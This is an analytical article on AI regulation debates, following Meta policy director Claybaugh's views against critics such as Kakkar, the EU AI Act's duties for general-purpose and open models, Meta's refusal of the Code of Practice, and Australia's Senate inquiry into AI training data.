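Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy, argued in Norway that whoever develops an AI system and makes it available should be responsible for it. He cited Hammurabi's law, which punished the builder of a house that collapsed. He also said he would be responsible if his foundation's AI reporting tool misquoted the panel. But Diplo builds and uses that tool, so the example doesn't show how to divide blame between Meta and a hospital.

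Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, was more worried about relying on companies to police themselves. She said companies often fail to disclose harms they know about. She wanted outside regulators and early studies of AI's effects on people.

Open developers can't see how people use their models, and critics of open release draw a stricter conclusion from this than Claybaugh does. They argue that because an open developer can't monitor a released model and correct mistakes, as a closed developer can, it needs stricter checks before release. Meta partly agrees. It told the NTIA that it concentrates on assessing models before release because it can't regain control of the weights. But it also said that it was too early to require specific tests, whereas the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

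Claybaugh's own principle supports the critics here, because the developer controls the data, the training, the tests and the decision to publish, and nobody who receives the model later can reverse that decision.

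## What she wants AI regulation to do

Claybaugh accepts that developers have duties, but she is wary of new laws aimed at AI itself. At the main session in Norway on 25 June 2025, she said there was "no lack of governance in this space". According to the Digital Watch transcript, she argued that many of the harms people worry about, such as misinformation and misuse of personal data, existed before ChatGPT and that countries already have laws about them. She wanted governments to check whether those laws still work "rather than seeking to regulate the technology".

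She also thought international talks about advanced AI had focused on safety and neglected what the technology could do for people, and she asked, "Can we talk about opportunity?"

### Kakkar's objections

Jhalak Kakkar replied that setting innovation against regulation creates a "false sense of dichotomy". Claybaugh had said that people don't agree on what AI's risks are. Kakkar saw that disagreement as a reason to start investigating the risks through audits, impact assessments and sandboxes (where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision). She thought governments could keep these measures light. If governments wait, she said, societies come to depend on a technology's early design and can only patch it later.

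A moderator, Guilherme Canela of UNESCO, put the objection to Claybaugh. "I guess I would agree, to be provocative," she said, and explained that she wanted people to discuss risks and benefits together. She and Kakkar differ mostly in emphasis on this point, since neither was asking anyone to stop innovating or ignore risk.

They also agreed that governments should check whether existing laws are fit for purpose. Kakkar listed data protection, competition and consumer law among those that apply to AI, but she was less confident that they would be adequate. Her example was competition law, which was hard to apply to internet platforms that charge their users nothing and attract new ones because so many people already use them. Governments have spent a couple of decades catching up, so even if existing law can be adapted to cover AI, that may happen too late.

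Claybaugh's method also requires people to name a harm before they can look for the law that covers it. She said people should be "very specific" about what they want to avoid. That works for fraud or discrimination, but Kakkar pointed out that fifteen years ago people didn't foresee social media's effects on children's mental health. A review of existing laws at the time wouldn't have found a gap that nobody was looking for. Claybaugh, whose company owns Facebook and Instagram, didn't answer this argument.

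She also didn't defend self-regulation by companies, which Kakkar said had failed across many industries over the past 150 years. A woman from the Mexican digital rights group R3D later asked about the environmental effects of Meta's data centres, and Claybaugh said she couldn't speak to that. Her answer is understandable from a privacy specialist, but it also illustrates Kakkar's point, because a company that assesses itself can leave out whatever it doesn't regard as an AI risk.

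### Risk assessments that outsiders can check

Claybaugh came closest to Kakkar's position in her response to Diane Hewitt-Mills, who runs a data protection firm. Hewitt-Mills suggested that AI companies document their risks and let an independent overseer review how they offset them. Claybaugh described this as a risk assessment that is "objective and transparent and auditable in some fashion", and called it a "proven and durable" way to govern.

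Her model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Before a company does something risky with personal data, it has to write down its plan, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will protect them. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator. The law doesn't list every harm in advance, so this approach partly addresses Kakkar's worry about unknown harms.

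Claybaugh said the approach made "a lot of sense" and expected AI regulation to adopt it eventually, but she did not say that governments should make it compulsory. She was also vague about who would do the checking. Kakkar wanted external regulators, but Claybaugh's "some set of external parties" could mean either a regulator with the power to demand documents or a consultant paid by the company.

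To get around the disagreement over risks, Canela suggested that the law could let companies decide what counts as a risk but require them to tell the public what they had decided and how they were handling those risks. Critics could then see what a company had left out. Claybaugh didn't reject the idea, but turned to the problem that open developers can't see how people use their models.

She was firmer about decisions that affect individuals. When AI helps decide who gets a job or a service, she said, "requirements" should be added, such as human involvement or transparency about how the decision was made. Mlindi Mashologu of the South African government wanted something similar for credit scoring, predictive policing and medical diagnosis. Many countries would need new legislation to impose such requirements, so Claybaugh is less attached to existing law than her opening argument suggested.

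### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Claybaugh told the main session that there was "kind of a consensus" among key EU policymakers that "maybe we went too far". Later she said that auditable risk assessment is what the Act "essentially proposes as a structure". She could support that structure and still find the Act's details excessive.

But "consensus" was too strong a word. Jovan Kurbalija agreed that Europe had probably moved too far, but EU officials at the same forum defended the law as "innovation-friendly", according to *EU's AI Act draws US criticism at UN* (Figueiredo, 2025). The next day, on a panel with Claybaugh, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission said the Act regulates uses of AI, not the technology, and estimated that it would leave 80 to 85% of AI systems alone, according to captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level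 review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025).

That describes only part of the law. The Act sets strict rules for particular uses, including hiring and access to essential services, the cases where Claybaugh wants extra requirements. But it also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, regardless of how people use the models. Those duties regulate the technology itself, and one reason for them is that only the developer knows how it trained the model.

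| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

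The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token, meaning a word or word fragment. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

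This is almost four times the threshold, so the 405B model gets no open source exemption. Meta could try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before these duties began in August 2025.

The 70-billion-weight version used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so an exemption would spare Meta some paperwork. But Llama's licence doesn't qualify. The Act requires a free and open source licence, and guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use once a company has too many users, as Llama's does at 700 million. Meta's later Glimmer models avoid this problem because they use the Apache 2.0 licence.

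Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models. It measures how much computing a developer used rather than what the model can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. Kurbalija said the EU was already reconsidering this test. The Act partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it.

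Claybaugh had complained in Geneva that regulators were trying to treat open and closed models alike. The Act does distinguish between them, but it makes only a small concession to open models and none to the most powerful ones. It would be odd to exempt those from safety testing because they are open, since nobody can recall published weights.

The guidelines are more lenient toward downstream developers. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A firm making a mathematics tutor will use far less than this, and even if it used more, its duties would cover only its own changes. This is close to the division of responsibility that Claybaugh asked for.

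### Why Meta refused the Code of Practice

The Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about two weeks after the Norway sessions. The Code turns the duties for general-purpose models into practical steps, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the Code to show that they are complying with the Act.

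Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta wouldn't sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would hold back AI in Europe, and noted that more than forty European companies had asked for a pause in applying the law.

The Commission replied that companies that did not sign the Code would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. Most of Meta's main rivals signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which shared some of Meta's worries about slowing Europe down. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Mistral signed even though it publishes open-weight models and had joined the appeal for a pause, so releasing weights did not in itself prevent a company from signing.

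Kaplan had a point about the Code's scope. Under the Code, for example, developers of the most powerful models should generally bring in independent evaluators, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. But Claybaugh had praised something close to independent checking in Norway. Kaplan didn't say in his short statement which measures Meta objected to, so it's unclear whether Meta rejected outside checks or something else, such as the copyright chapter.

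Meta must still follow the law even though it refused to sign the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion.

Claybaugh was right that Europe would reconsider parts of the Act. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. But the delayed rules are the ones closest to what she wants, and the duties on models, which Meta has fought, went ahead on time.

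### What happened in Australia

Claybaugh's appearance before the Australian Senate inquiry on 11 September 2024 is a practical test of relying on existing law. Senator Tony Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI, and she denied it. When Senator David Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken every public photo and text on Facebook and Instagram since 2007 unless the user had made it private, she answered "Correct."

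She added that Meta didn't use the accounts of people under 18. But Muscat reported in *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data* (2024) that the training data could include photos of children that adults had posted. Europeans could opt out, but Meta's executives said they would not offer Australians that option, according to InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they've been stealing Aussie content to 'train AI tools'* (2024).

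Claybaugh said Europe had not settled how existing privacy law applied to AI training. Meta had paused the launch of its AI products there, and it offered the opt-out in response to that legal uncertainty.

Her explanation partly supports her argument. The GDPR, the law that helped Europeans, took effect more than four years before ChatGPT appeared and doesn't mention language models. Regulators applied it to a new technology without waiting for the AI Act. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after talks with the Irish regulator, and gave people a form for objecting.

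Australia's Privacy Act dates from 1988 and contains no equivalent right to object. Meta had already built an opt-out for Europe but chose not to offer it to Australians. Relying on existing law therefore protects people only as well as their own country's laws do. Making an old post private doesn't help much either, because it doesn't undo any training that has already used the post.

Meta's written evidence also raises doubts about how much auditing it would accept. When senators asked about copyrighted works, the company answered that documenting and disclosing individual items of training data was "infeasible" at such a scale, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. Although an itemised list would be enormous, Meta can describe its data by category, as Claybaugh did when she told senators which accounts it left out. The EU requires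 a summary of roughly this kind, covering the main sources, the largest websites and whether the developer used data from its own users, which is most of what the senators wanted to know.

The inquiry's final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, published in November 2024, went against the approach Claybaugh later recommended in Norway. The committee accused Meta, Google and Amazon of evading its questions about data. It called for a dedicated law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, because adapting existing laws one by one would leave gaps and inconsistencies. It also cited a government paper that found a more basic problem, which is that many laws assume a human made the decision, so it's unclear who is responsible when an AI system did.

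Some people outside the industry took a view closer to Claybaugh's. Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, told the inquiry that existing discrimination laws already covered new technology. She wanted governments to adapt such laws first and then write specific rules for any remaining gaps. McGrath and Reynolds, the opposition's senators on the committee, argued in their *Dissenting report* that safeguards shouldn't get in the way of AI's opportunities.

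The committee's least convincing recommendation was to class all general-purpose models as high-risk, whatever people use them for. Its reasons included the companies' market power and their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. Evasive answers are a good reason to require disclosure, but they don't show that every language model is dangerous. The committee also argued that firms able to build such models can afford to comply, which is true of Meta but not necessarily of a university that releases a small one.

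The government's eventual approach was much closer to Claybaugh's than to the committee's. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI, and it didn't promise a dedicated AI law. It has funded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise regulators, but the institute can't regulate anyone. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use. This is one of the protections Claybaugh favoured for decisions about jobs and services.

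The response said work to modernise the Privacy Act was continuing. It did not promise Australians a way to keep their posts out of AI training, the gap her testimony had exposed.

### Agreeing on rules between countries

In Geneva in May 2024, Claybaugh was optimistic about international cooperation. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she saw "some nice convergence" between companies' voluntary commitments to governments and the G7's principles and code of conduct.

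A year later she told the main session in Norway that countries didn't necessarily agree on "what the risks are and whether there are risks", but the next day she described a "coherence of approach" among the various frameworks. She may have meant that governments agree on general principles but not on how to apply them. Every country can easily endorse transparency, but it is much harder for them to agree on the kind of test an auditor needs, one that shows when a model has become too dangerous.

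In April 2025, twenty organisations published reports on how they were following the G7's code. Yoichi Iida, the former Japanese official who chaired the second day's panel, said the reports were a useful source of practical information but "a little bit difficult to read and understand".

Claybaugh told that panel she wanted fewer new principles and more practical help, including a shared library of AI tests. She warned that conflicting national rules would be a problem for companies whose technology crosses borders. Heikkilä also wanted fewer overlapping initiatives. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government had a different priority, access to computing power. He said everybody spoke the same language at every forum, and India needed at least 50,000 specialised chips to start with.

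Claybaugh and Heikkilä both supported plans for a UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members over US objections. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do. The dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons.

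Neither body can make binding rules, and neither can the Internet Governance Forum. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) reports that an expert group advised against a separate track for governments, fearing it could turn the forum into a negotiating body. The UN panel could help countries agree on the evidence about AI's risks, which Claybaugh said was missing. But the EU and national governments will still write the rules, so the fragmentation she worries about is likely to continue.
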